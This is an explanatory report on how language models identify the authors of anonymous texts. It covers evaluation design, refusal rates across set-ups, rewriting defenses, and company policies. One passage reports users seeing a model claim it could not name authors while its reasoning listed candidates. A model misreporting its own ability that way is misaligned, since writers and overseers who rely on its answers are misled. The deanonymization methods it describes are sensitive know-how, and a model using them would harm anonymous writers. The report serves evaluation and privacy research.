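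Court rulings should still be harder to trace than Hacker News accounts. A judge writes them, so they contain little of the defendant's style, and most defendants have no public profile that repeats the facts of the case. If no newspaper covered the case, there may be nothing for an agent to find. The risk is hard to measure even for those who anonymize the rulings. Controlled experiments are "almost impossible", according to slides from Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (2025) about a project to anonymize up to 1.5 million German verdicts a year.

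## How should this ability be evaluated?

To score a model that names authors, a researcher has to know who wrote each text. This is easy for a signed book review, but for an anonymous complaint about an employer, the researcher would have to unmask the writer first or rely on a guess that nobody can check. Researchers therefore cannot properly test a model on the people with the most to lose from being identified, and every study has to use other writers in their place.

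### Where the right answers come from

The simplest way is to ask writers to contribute private texts, as Desai and colleagues did with 398 reviews. This avoids unmasking anyone without their consent. But volunteers tend to be the researchers' own colleagues, who publish far more than most people, so the result overstates the risk to an ordinary writer. Volunteers may also withhold their most revealing texts, which can make the risk look smaller than it is.

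An institution that already knows who wrote its records can run the test itself. The Swiss court that checked models' guesses about its own rulings did a version of this, and so did Hal Daumé III with the ICML reviews, with approval from a university ethics board. The reviewers had written anonymously and expected to stay anonymous, so his study comes closer than any other study with known answers to testing the people whose anonymity is at stake. But this kind of test reveals little about people unlike those in the records, and it puts confidential text on other companies' computers. Daumé sent the AI companies only the reviews and kept the list of names to himself, but each reply contained a guess at the reviewer's name, and more than half of Fable 5.2's guesses were right. The terms of the services he used ruled out training on these exchanges, and for DeepSeek's model he used only hosts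 that keep no data.

Signed texts newer than the model are easy to collect and allow a fresh test for every release, but tests on them overstate the danger because people who sign their work write in their usual voice about their usual subjects. The choice of texts can also bias the results in either direction. Desai and colleagues asked Claude to suggest Reddit forums with enough long posts, and it may have suggested forums that were well represented in its training data. But they also left out comments with sensitive disclosures, which are common on throwaway accounts and could make the writer easier to identify.

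Lermen and colleagues tested models on people who had linked their own accounts, after removing the links. As they acknowledge, such people may never have cared about anonymity, so a model probably identifies a larger share of them than it would of other people. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other people, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on an average profile. Their own results make this doubtful. Their web-searching agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the academics on Reddit and 3% of the Reddit users who had asked for career advice, though the two Reddit groups were small.

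Splitting accounts in two gives researchers thousands of pairs known to match, without unmasking anyone. This method overstates the danger because each person wrote both halves under one username and had no reason to keep them apart. The film test made the task even easier by including only people who had mentioned at least one film in both halves. But splitting an account can also remove clues. Someone who runs two accounts at once may complain about the same train delay on both, but the researchers discarded a year of comments between the two halves, so no such match was possible.

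Split accounts are good for comparing methods, because every method is tested on the same large set of people. An institution's own records give a much more convincing estimate of how many anonymous writers a model could name.

### Errors that spoil a test

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its answer key is correct. The best-known error is using a text that was in the model's training data with the author's name attached. Recent texts mostly avoid this, but a story that a magazine publishes in October may have appeared on the author's blog in March. Models also have different release dates, and about 23% of the public texts in the study by Desai and colleagues were online before Google released Gemini 4 Argon.

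A private text is safer to test with, but one behind a login page may still be in a model's training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's web crawler doesn't open password-protected pages, but its training data also includes private datasets. Outsiders can't look up what those datasets contain.

Chat apps add another problem by passing the model information that the user doesn't see. This can include the account holder's name, notes from earlier conversations and the user's standing instructions, which are also a sample of the user's style. Private modes don't always remove this information. One person asked Claude in such a mode what it knew about him and learned that the app had supplied his city. Researchers can avoid most of this by using the API and checking what they send.

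If web search is on, a model may find the text itself or other pages by the same author. Search is worth testing because real searchers will use it, but those results should be reported separately. Search is a particular risk with accounts whose owners have identified themselves, because the researcher removes the link to their real name from the test material, but an agent could still find it on their public profile.

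AI-written samples lower the measured accuracy. Fable 5.2 named an author for 85% of the 34 papers that Pangram labeled as human-written, 41% of the 56 it labeled as mixed and 13% of the 30 it labeled as AI-generated. Those groups have different authors, so AI use may not explain the whole gap. But if people use chatbots to write more of their text each year, measured accuracy on new papers could fall even as models get better at identifying who wrote human prose.

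Finally, people tend to report successes more often than failures. Suppose 420 people ask a model to name them and it succeeds with 20. If half of those 20 post about it, along with one in 40 of the 400 it failed to name, readers will see ten successes and ten failures. The model will seem to work half the time, when its real success rate is about 5%.

### Stevens's test

Stevens's April 2026 experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret an informal result. He cleared his standing instructions, changed the name on his account and used the app's private mode. His request contained the two paragraphs about jiu-jitsu and an introduction in his own words, so the model received more of his writing than the sample. He checked that the model could not name him from the introduction alone.

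On the first day, Opus 4.7 named him in at least 90% of his attempts. A day later, under what he believed were the same conditions, the rate was about 15%. He could still get the right answer with web search off, and when his internet connection appeared to come from Poland, so neither search nor his location can fully explain the successes. He couldn't explain the drop either, though the date in the app's hidden instructions had changed, and the company may have changed other things users can't see.

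Other people's results were just as mixed. One person tried Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, each in normal and private mode, and all four attempts failed. The model gave another person the names of three better-known writers. Several people succeeded with their own texts, while others found that the model named them only when the subject matter revealed who they were.

Stevens argued that even a 10% success rate would support his claim, which is reasonable because a random guess would essentially never produce his name. But it would help to know how often the model gives his name when someone else's paragraphs follow the same introduction. It would also help to keep the test conditions constant. If he had tried only on the first day, he would have reported near-certain identification, and if he had started a day later, he might have given up after a few failures. Repeating the same API request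 many times with a fixed version of a model would have avoided much of this uncertainty.

### Refusals can hide an ability

A model that names nobody may be unable to identify the author, or it may be able to make a good guess but withhold it. A test that counts both as failures will underestimate the ability of a model that often withholds its guesses.

Desai and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments in four set-ups. They used either a plain question or the study's full instructions, which require an answer, and sent each version through both the API and Claude Code. For Claude Code, they disabled the tools and removed the account's email address. The sample overrepresents comments by users familiar to the model, so the totals are useful only for comparing the four set-ups.

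| Set-up | Right name | Wrong name | Refused or blocked | Said it could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plain question | 22 | 12 | 443 | 23 |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 145 | 146 | 200 | 9 |
| API, plain question | 157 | 139 | 78 | 126 |
| API, full instructions | 181 | 299 | 18 | 2 |

Fable 5.2 named 4% of the authors in one set-up and 36% in another. Someone who tried only the plain question in Claude Code could easily conclude that the model is no threat to Reddit users.

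Leaving refusals out of the calculation doesn't solve the problem. With the full instructions, the model would then score 48% in Claude Code and 38% through the API, even though it produced fewer correct names in Claude Code. The fairest approach is to report all four columns.

In the table, the full instructions, which insist on an answer, produced 24 more right names through the API than the plain question did, but also 160 more wrong ones. So the model was usually right when it answered that it couldn't tell. A test should insist on an answer to measure how many authors a model can identify, and ask a plain question to measure how many people it would wrongly name in ordinary use.

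### What AI companies report

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card describing the tests they ran beforehand. Neither of two recent cards features this ability prominently, although both came out after Piper's report in April.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, has more than 300 pages. Its table of contents lists tests on biological weapons, hacking, conversations about suicide, political bias and running a simulated vending business. No heading mentions naming authors or linking accounts. The section on harmful requests could include some questions of this kind, but testing whether a model declines them doesn't measure how many people the model could name.

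OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important about the release's safety. These include cyberattacks, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and whether the model stays within its assigned tasks, but not the identification of anonymous people. OpenAI says it filters its training data to reduce personal information. It would be useful to know whether this makes authors harder to recognize, since a filter that removes phone numbers may leave bylines in place.

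The companies already use most of the methods a proper test would need. Anthropic tests Mythos 5 to see what the underlying model can do, and tests Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to see what the public will get. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted results across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving a single score.

The results would depend heavily on the model's effort setting. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest effort, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest. Author identification could reasonably count as either. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on Reddit users whom the model rated as only a little familiar. It named 8% of them at low effort and 38% at the highest. A company that treated this as a safety test and ran it only at the lowest effort would miss most of the danger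 to those people.

### A test to run before release

A company has a big advantage over outside researchers because it can search its own training data. It could measure how much of each volunteer's writing the data included and confirm that the test texts were not in it.

The company would begin by recruiting several hundred volunteers, from famous authors to people who have published almost nothing. Some should have a pseudonymous account they are willing to reveal to the testers. An independent group could hold the list of names and do the scoring, so the company never sees the names. It would be better to have more volunteers than more texts from each.

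Each volunteer would supply unpublished texts written without AI, including some on subjects they have never discussed in public. The testers would cut each text to several lengths, such as 50, 200 and 1,000 words. Using the same texts at every length is important for isolating the effect of length. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, but different people wrote the short and long stories, so length may not explain the whole difference.

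The testers would then run every text several times in each condition, at low and maximum effort and with and without web search. They would use the model with and without its safeguards. They should also finalize the model's instructions on a separate set of texts before the test, as Lermen and colleagues did with their split Reddit accounts. Otherwise they may tune the instructions to the people in the test and report a result that nobody else can match.

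Some of the tests should supply a list of candidates, and some of those lists should leave out the real author. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers for 2,000 of the ICML reviews and told it to choose from the list, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. But about 16% of these reviews were by people who had kept their names off the list, so for roughly 320 reviews the model could follow its instructions only by naming the wrong person. A manager could also give a model a list of suspects that omits the real author, so the test should allow the model to answer "none of these" and record how often it does. Lermen and colleagues included a similar check for account linking, with 5,000 Reddit users who had no match among the candidates.

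One especially useful number to report would be recall at a fixed precision, such as 90%, because it allows a fair comparison between a model that guesses freely and one that rarely answers.

The other measure is the number of false names per thousand texts, which reflects the danger to people who didn't write them. With a cutoff of 25% stated confidence, Fable 5.2 gave about 33 false names per thousand of the recent texts. Suppose that rate held for a staff survey with 1,000 comments, only ten of them by people the model could recognize. Even if it named all ten correctly, more than three quarters of the names it gave would be wrong. The rate might be higher or lower for such a survey, so the company should measure it separately on texts by people the model can't know.

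Small tests can't show that a model rarely names the wrong author. If a model makes no such errors on 1,000 independent texts, the true rate could still be as high as about three per thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one per thousand would take about 3,000 texts with no such errors.

Even this test would rely on volunteers, who don't write as cautiously as someone who fears being fired and may not write as angrily either. Institutions such as conferences and courts could partly address this by testing models on their own records and publishing only the totals.

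### What researchers should withhold

Research on this ability can help people who want to unmask someone, and the two largest recent studies dealt with that risk differently. Lermen and colleagues described their method in general terms but withheld the code, the processed data and the agent's exact instructions. Desai and colleagues published their instructions but withheld the private texts and every name the models produced. They also told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

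It made sense for the single-text study to publish its instructions and for Lermen and colleagues to withhold their code. The full instructions in the single-text study produced only 24 more correct names out of 500 than a plain question anyone could think of, so keeping them secret would have protected very few people. A working program that links thousands of accounts would save an attacker a lot of effort. But without the code, nobody else can find out why Lermen and colleagues report two recall figures for the LinkedIn test. They could have let a few vetted researchers inspect the code without releasing it to everyone.

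Evaluators should keep the names that models produce private, because a correct name exposes the author and a wrong one casts suspicion on somebody else. Even a table of results can reveal too much if it covers only a few people, for example by showing that a model recognized every anonymous reviewer in a small field.

It is harder to say whether researchers should try to identify people who are really anonymous. Lermen and colleagues avoided this on Hacker News and Reddit but made an exception for the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, noting that an earlier paper had already reported a similar attack. That is a weak justification, since at least three of their nine matches were new. They published no names, which limits the harm, but they had no certain way to check the matches. If an experiment exposes people without their consent, its results should at least be verifiable.

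## Can writers protect themselves by changing how they write?

Writers can disguise a text in three classic ways: imitating somebody else, consciously avoiding their own habits, or having a machine rewrite it. Researchers call rewriting "obfuscation" when it makes the author harder to recognize but keeps the meaning. All three methods worked at least partly against older attribution programs, which mostly measured style. Language models also use the text's subject matter, which a writer can't change without saying something else.

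### Three classic strategies

In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt recruited 45 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each supplied about 6,500 words of formal writing, such as school essays or work reports. They then wrote 500 words about their neighborhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. They also read an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their own day in his style. The whole task took about an hour.

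Three attribution programs each picked an author for every passage from pools of 5 to 40 people. On undisguised writing, even the weakest program was right between 25% and 63% of the time, depending on the size of the pool. On the disguised passages, two of the programs did no better than guessing, and the third did only somewhat better. The programs also attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy, depending on the program. Many participants said they had tried to "dumb down" their writing, and the texts did have shorter sentences and simpler words.

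Machine translation worked less well. The researchers took texts by 12 earlier volunteers and translated them into German, Japanese or both, then back into English. The most accurate program identified the author 84.5% of the time from the originals and still 75% of the time after Google's service had translated them through both languages. The translations also garbled the meaning. One began "You are dead" where the original, a line from *The Road*, was about how the things you put into your head stay there forever.

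The conscious disguises may have been less effective than they appeared. Participants described a neighborhood, but the programs had learned their styles from essays and reports, so the change of subject may have caused part of the drop in accuracy. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) obtained similar results but concluded that the original study had overstated the defenses' effectiveness because it lacked a control group of people who did the same task without disguising their style. It also concluded that translation should be re-examined as a defense.

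Another early result is less encouraging than it sounds. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2006 experiment on the Federalist Papers in which changing 14 words per thousand was enough to reverse a program's verdict. But the researchers changed only the word counts and never rewrote the essays. Writing natural sentences that produce the desired counts is much harder.

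### What a rewrite leaves behind

Language models have made the third strategy much easier to use. *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) found that simply instructing a model to write differently reduced the accuracy of standard attribution programs to close to chance and preserved the meaning. Adding a persona or sample texts to the instruction often weakened the protection. Small open models did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a whistleblower can run one on a personal computer instead of sending a confidential complaint to an AI company.

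An invented example shows what such a rewrite can and can't remove. Suppose a hospital pharmacist posts this:

> Honestly, I've definately said this before -- the new rota at Eastmere General leaves two pharmacists to check 300 charts a night, which is (frankly) bonkers.

A model might return:

> The new schedule at Eastmere General requires two pharmacists to check 300 charts each night, which is unreasonable.

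The misspelling, the double hyphen, the brackets, "honestly", "frankly", "bonkers", the British word "rota" and the hint that the author has complained before are gone. But the hospital, the profession and the numbers remain, so colleagues would have very few suspects. The pharmacist could write "Some hospital staff have too much work at night" instead, which would be much safer, but an inspector would have nothing to investigate.

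### Hiding the author without ruining the text

Every method of disguising writing style has to hide the author while preserving the text's meaning and keeping it readable. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *I Am No One* by changing only the habits that stand out. A small language model reads five samples of a person's writing, describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, and then rewrites new texts to suppress those traits.

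The table shows their results on posts by ten bloggers. The author score is the F1 score, from 0 to 100, of a program that tries to identify the blogger, so lower is better for the writer. Similarity compares embeddings of the original and the rewrite. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and a very high value usually means that the text is hard to read.

| Version | Author score | Similarity of meaning | Perplexity |
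|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 1.00 | 41 |
| Paraphrase with strong random noise | 7.1 | 0.59 | 8,770 |
| Paraphrase with weaker noise | 58.1 | 0.81 | 928 |
| Plain paraphrase | 36.6 | 0.75 | 56 |
| Rewrite in a neutral style | 24.1 | 0.69 | 42 |
| Rewrite guided by the style description | 26.0 | 0.70 | 42 |

Strong noise hides the author best but produces gibberish. A common way to score the trade-off overlooks this:

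gain = S′/S − A′/A

Here S is the similarity of meaning, A is the author score, and the marks denote the rewritten text. Strong noise scores 0.59 − 0.11 = 0.48 and the guided rewrite only 0.70 − 0.39 = 0.31, so the gibberish wins. Khan and colleagues therefore add perplexity, P:

gain = ½ [S′/S + min(P/P′, 1)] − A′/A

The guided rewrite now scores 0.44 and strong noise 0.19. Any such formula gives each aim a fixed weight, but a whistleblower may accept clumsy prose that a novelist would not publish.

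The style description added little. Asking for a neutral style hid the bloggers slightly better when the description was left out, which fits Wang's finding that simple instructions are enough. Plain paraphrasing did the least damage to the text on Khan and colleagues' own measures of meaning, although they write that it did the most. In one of their successful examples, the program no longer recognized the blogger, but the rewrite lost the blogger's point by changing "an interesting article on human stupidity" to "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns".

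An attacker can also adapt. In a test on Google reviews, rewriting lowered the author score from 77 to 21 when the program had learned only from original reviews. The score was 35 when the program had learned from rewritten ones. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) found that a model told to imitate the original author could gradually restore part of a disguised style, although obfuscation usually prevailed.

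### Guided rewriting and whole accounts

Writers can also use an attacker's analysis to disguise their style. Zhang and Zhang built a stylometry-assisted agent to identify journalists. The agent can list the features that revealed an author's identity and suggest changes, such as varying sentence length or replacing a favorite technical term. A model then rewrites the article to follow those suggestions.

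| Version of the article | F1, one suspected journalist | Author among the agent's top three names, no suspects given |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Guided rewriting clearly worked better than plain paraphrasing, especially when the agent already had a suspect. But the same agent supplied the advice and tested the result, so an attacker who looks at other features might still recognize the journalist.

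These methods also treat each text separately, while a searcher can combine everything an account has posted. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, address this by choosing rewrites for a whole account together. Their system summarizes each post, has a model write several new versions, and picks the version c with the lowest

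score(c) = α × (similarity to the same person's other posts) − (1 − α) × (similarity to the most similar other users)

where α sets the balance between the two. The goal is for two sets of posts by one person to resemble each other less and to resemble other people's posts more.

When each set contained a single rewritten Reddit post, a searcher's top eight out of 250 accounts included the right one 2.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The protection weakened as the number of posts grew. With 16 rewritten blog posts in each set, the top eight included the right blogger 61% of the time, compared with 84% and 94% for two earlier methods. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that making posts resemble other people's may also lead a searcher to blame one of those people.

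### Rewriting against models that know the author

Most of these experiments tested programs or agents that compare a text with known samples. Desai and colleagues tested whether rewriting also works against models that name authors from memory. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to hide the author's style and keep the content, and then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author. The table gives the percentage of correct names, averaged over the two rewrites. For the journal reviews, they used a subset of about 700.

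| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six people | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting reduced the number of authors Opus 5.5 correctly named by more than 60% for private reviews, less than 40% for Reddit comments and about 10% for papers. A rewritten paper still describes the same method and cites the same work, and a rewritten story keeps its plot and setting. The result for private reviews is harder to generalize because six people wrote them all. Testing rewriting on the thousands of ICML reviews would have shown whether it protects reviewers in general, but the researchers did not do this.

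Rewriting protected well-known authors the least. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and still identified an average of 27.5 after rewriting. This is probably because a model trained on a lot of someone's work has learned many clues besides style, such as recurring settings, themes and kinds of character, and plenty of these remain after the stylistic clues are removed. For a less familiar author, the model may have had few clues to begin with.

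The figures may also understate the risk, because Desai and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5 from the original comments, so it would probably name more from the rewritten ones too.

Rewriting a genuine text with AI can also make it look fake. In a separate test, Fable 5.2 correctly judged the prose to be AI-written in 81% of texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. An editor or regulator who notices that a complaint is written in AI prose may doubt that it comes from a real employee.

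### What deletion can still do

Deleting an old post doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Training spreads a text's influence across billions of parameters shared with the rest of the training data, so there is no separate record of the post to erase. A company could leave the post out when it trains a new model, but the company's data may still include an older copy of the website.

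Copies of posts can last for decades. The Blog Authorship Corpus contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers. Researchers collected them in August 2004, so the corpus would still include posts by a blogger who deleted everything in 2005. Khan and colleagues used posts from it in 2026, as did Ma and colleagues.

Deletion is more useful against people who have not started looking yet. A web-searching agent can't open a deleted page unless an archive has kept it, and someone linking accounts needs posts to compare. Deleting the few posts that mention an employer, a city or a rare hobby may be worthwhile even when a model has already learned the writer's style.

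### Separate accounts, fewer details and shorter posts

Writers can use a new account for a sensitive subject to keep their older posts out of its history. A longer history makes a writer easier to identify. Ma and colleagues cite a Reddit experiment in which the right author was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time when the searcher had one comment and 93% of the time when the searcher had 16. In their own Reddit data, eight unaltered posts were enough to put the right account in the top eight every time.

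The separation fails if both accounts mention the same knee operation or the same obscure films. It also does little for people who have published a lot under their real names. If Piper opened a new account, a model could name her directly from the text, without linking the account to an old one.

Leaving out personal details is the best protection against a search based on facts. Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent had much less success with accounts that revealed little about their owners. Omitting details protects less against a model that recognizes the writing style, and the details may be the reason for writing, as in the pharmacist's complaint.

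Shorter posts give a model less text to analyze, but no length is safe for everyone, as Piper's 125 words showed. Splitting a long post into ten short ones under the same username doesn't help, because a searcher can put them back together.

Writers who have published little can probably protect themselves better by using a separate account with few personal details than by rewriting alone, and they can do both. Famous authors have no option that works as well.

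### Imitation and style as proof

A model that can recognize a writer may also be able to imitate them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, but no writing samples. The model wrote two comments in the style of each account, and the researchers then asked it who had written them.

For 166 of the accounts, Opus 5.5 had both said it was familiar with the username and identified the user from real comments. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to the intended user for 74 of these (45%). It did so for only 9 of the 219 accounts it had called familiar but failed to identify, and for none of the 149 it had neither called familiar nor identified.

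The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it may have recognized its own caricature of a user, or just the user's favorite subject. Desai and colleagues did not test whether the comments would fool another model or the user's friends. Other evidence suggests that forgery is not easy. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* reports that imitations by language models did not fool methods built to check authorship. Desai and colleagues also cite work in which older models such as GPT-4o struggled to imitate ordinary people from a few samples.

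Even an imperfect imitation could do harm if people trust a model to identify authors. A forger could write an abusive anonymous post in a colleague's style, and an employer who asked a model who wrote it might get the colleague's name. People with a lot of writing online are the most exposed to this, and they are also the easiest to identify correctly.

Real authors can also deny what they wrote by claiming it was forged. A style match is still a useful lead, but it can't show by itself whether a text was written by the person it resembles or by an imitator. In 2012, Brennan and colleagues advised against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases unless there was almost no chance that the writer had altered their style. They gave this advice after amateurs had fooled the programs with about an hour's work, and a language model can now produce an imitation in seconds.

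## When should an AI company's model refuse to name an author?

Writers can do only so much to disguise their style, so their anonymity may depend on how a model responds when someone pastes in a text and asks who wrote it. The company that makes the model can train it to decline, but the model usually has little besides the text to help it tell whether the person asking is a manager with an anonymous complaint or a historian with an unsigned pamphlet.

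### What a right name can lead to

Employers sometimes go to great trouble to find their critics. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a recently hired executive. They never did, and in 2018 British regulators fined Staley more than £640,000. Today a manager could paste such a letter into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, without involving anyone else. Piper predicted in April 2026 that within a year or two companies would be able to identify who wrote anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers.

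Governments can do far worse. In 2021 a Saudi court sentenced the aid worker Abdulrahman al-Sadhan to 20 years in prison over tweets from an anonymous satirical account. Neither case involved a language model, but both show why people may want to identify an author. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could link accounts to find dissidents and journalists, and that hostile groups could pick out important employees and befriend them online. Desai and colleagues also mention survivors of abuse, whose safety can depend on nobody connecting them with their account.

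Piper, who is gay, points out that for most of American history people like her could hardly have described their lives under their own names. She thinks anonymity is worth having even though it also shelters Nazis and people who make a living from provoking others. A model that refuses to name authors will protect all of these people.

### What a wrong name can lead to

Naming the wrong author harms someone who may never have seen the text and who will find it hard to prove they didn't write it. Don Foster, a literature professor, became famous in 1996 for recognizing the journalist Joe Klein's style in the anonymous political novel *Primary Colors*. In 2003 he published a magazine article that cast suspicion on the scientist Steven Hatfill for the anthrax letters that had killed five Americans. Hatfill sued and settled, and the US government later cleared him. Foster's earlier success must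 have made the accusation more believable. People would likewise be more inclined to believe a wrong name if it came from a model that is usually right.

Some attempts to identify an author never reach a clear answer. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes an attempt by the *New York Times* reporter John Carreyrou to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. Stylometric software gave him unsatisfactory results, so he took a more hands-on approach, comparing vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings. He concluded that Satoshi is the British computer scientist Adam Back, who denies it. Many people believe Satoshi owns a fortune in bitcoin, so Back could become a target for thieves whether or not Carreyrou is right.

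Institutions already ask chatbots about authorship. In May 2026 the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI to write the story. According to Desai and colleagues, the literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it. As far as anyone could establish, the author was innocent of misconduct. An employer could just as easily ask Claude which employee wrote a complaint.

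### Legitimate reasons to ask

Identifying an author can also stop a killer. In 1995 *The Washington Post* published a manifesto by the Unabomber, whose mail bombs had killed three people. David Kaczynski recognized his brother Ted's ideas and phrases in it, and the FBI arrested Ted the following year.

Journalists also have reasons to ask who wrote a text. In 2013 *The Sunday Times* received a tip that the unknown crime novelist Robert Galbraith was J. K. Rowling, and reported this after experts compared the prose. She confirmed it, though she would have preferred to keep the secret longer.

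Other requests threaten nobody's safety. A historian may want to know who wrote an eighteenth-century pamphlet, and heirs may dispute which of two dead authors wrote a manuscript. A teacher may suspect that someone else wrote a student's essay. Investigators may want to know whether one person runs 50 supposedly independent accounts. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

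Most of these people don't need a model to name a living stranger from memory. The historian is studying a dead author. The teacher has the student's earlier essays, and the investigators have the 50 accounts, so a model could compare the texts without naming anyone. A refusal hinders journalists and detectives the most, because they often want the name of a living person who doesn't want them to know it.

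Writers may also want to test their own texts, as Piper did, to find out whether a model can identify them. But the model can't tell whether a text belongs to the person asking, and a manager could easily claim to have written the complaint. Writers can learn a lot without asking the model to name anyone, by asking it to rate how familiar their public name is. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon only a name or username and asked for such a rating, from 0 to 3. The two models correctly attributed about 60% of texts by writers they rated 3, but at most 4% of texts by writers they rated 0. A low rating is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that this model or the next one can't identify the author of a particular text.

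### What models do now

Current models seldom refuse. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were the most cautious in the study by Desai and colleagues, yet through the API each refused to name an author for fewer than 2% of the texts, counting both written refusals and requests that Anthropic's filters blocked. The models also sometimes answered "anonymous", usually because they found too little evidence. With those answers included, Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of the texts and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%. Of the 162 replies in which Fable 5.2 itself declined or answered "anonymous", only 50 mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

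Fable 5.2 behaved very differently in Claude Code. It gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments there, compared with 14 through the API. The researchers repeated the comparison with 500 signed peer reviews and a plain question about who wrote each one:

| Fable 5.2's reply | API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 128 | 47 |
| Wrong name | 166 | 17 |
| Refused or blocked | 38 | 218 |
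| Said it could not tell | 168 | 218 |

In Claude Code, the model gave 90% fewer wrong names and 63% fewer right ones, so on these reviews its caution protected people it might have falsely named more than it protected the real authors. With the same plain question about Reddit comments, wrong and right names both fell by more than 85%.

Desai and colleagues don't explain the difference. They had replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own and turned off its tools, so neither is a likely cause. Claude Code's safety filter produced only 13 of the 218 refusals in the table, and the model wrote the rest. The model refused far less often through the API, which is easier to use for processing thousands of texts.

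When the model refused the plain question about Reddit comments in Claude Code, it cited the harm of naming the wrong person in 422 of 443 cases, privacy in six and the writer's anonymity in two. For peer reviews, it cited the harm of naming the wrong person in 113 of 205 written refusals, anonymity in 78 and privacy in 38, sometimes giving several reasons. A stated reason may not be the real one. But if models decline mainly because they might be wrong, they could become more willing to name authors as they get better at identifying them, although anonymous writers need the opposite.

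Models sometimes take account of who might be harmed. Opus 4.7 was reluctant to say who wrote Piper's old college application essay, and Piper attributed this to an instinct against identifying a student applying to college.

### Was Claude Opus 4.8 unwilling or unable?

Opus 4.7 had named Stevens from two paragraphs about jiu-jitsu, but Stevens found that its successor refused much more often to name an author. Several other users noticed a similar change. If Anthropic had trained the newer model to withhold names, it might still be able to identify authors.

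Some of the evidence does suggest that models are unwilling to name an author. One user described refusals in which Opus 4.8 insisted that it couldn't do the task and treated reports of earlier successes as a mistake or a trick. Another noticed that Claude sometimes listed people from the author's industry in its reasoning, even when the text had nothing to do with that industry, and then answered that it had no idea who the author was. Claude may have been hiding a good guess, or it may not have been confident enough to give one.

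But Opus 4.8 also did worse when it answered. Stevens reported that its guesses about him were always wrong. A third user, who has published a great deal, tried an article that Opus 4.7 recognized at once. Opus 4.8 first refused, then gave 20 wrong names. Opus 4.8 had earlier named the same user from 500 words of an unpublished post, so it had not lost the ability altogether. Someone else pointed out that it was also worse than Opus 4.7 on an unrelated benchmark, which would fit a general side effect of training.

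The most likely explanation is that the model both refuses more often and guesses less accurately, but a few users testing their own texts can't establish how much each contributes. Anthropic could find out by giving the same texts to the finished model and to a version from before the training that shapes how it responds to users. Any drop in ability didn't last, since the later models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 readily name authors through the API.

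If a model claims to be unable to name an author when it is only unwilling, writers who test it on their own texts will believe that they are safe. "I don't guess who wrote private texts" is a better refusal than "I can't tell", because it can be true whether or not the model recognizes the author.

### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The same section allows journalism, authorized security research, and legal research and analysis by courts and law enforcement agencies, as long as these don't serve a forbidden purpose.

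The policy is harder to apply to police use. It also forbids using Claude to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, including whom to investigate. Telling a detective who wrote a ransom note would amount to suggesting whom to investigate, even if the detective called the request legal analysis. However, Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

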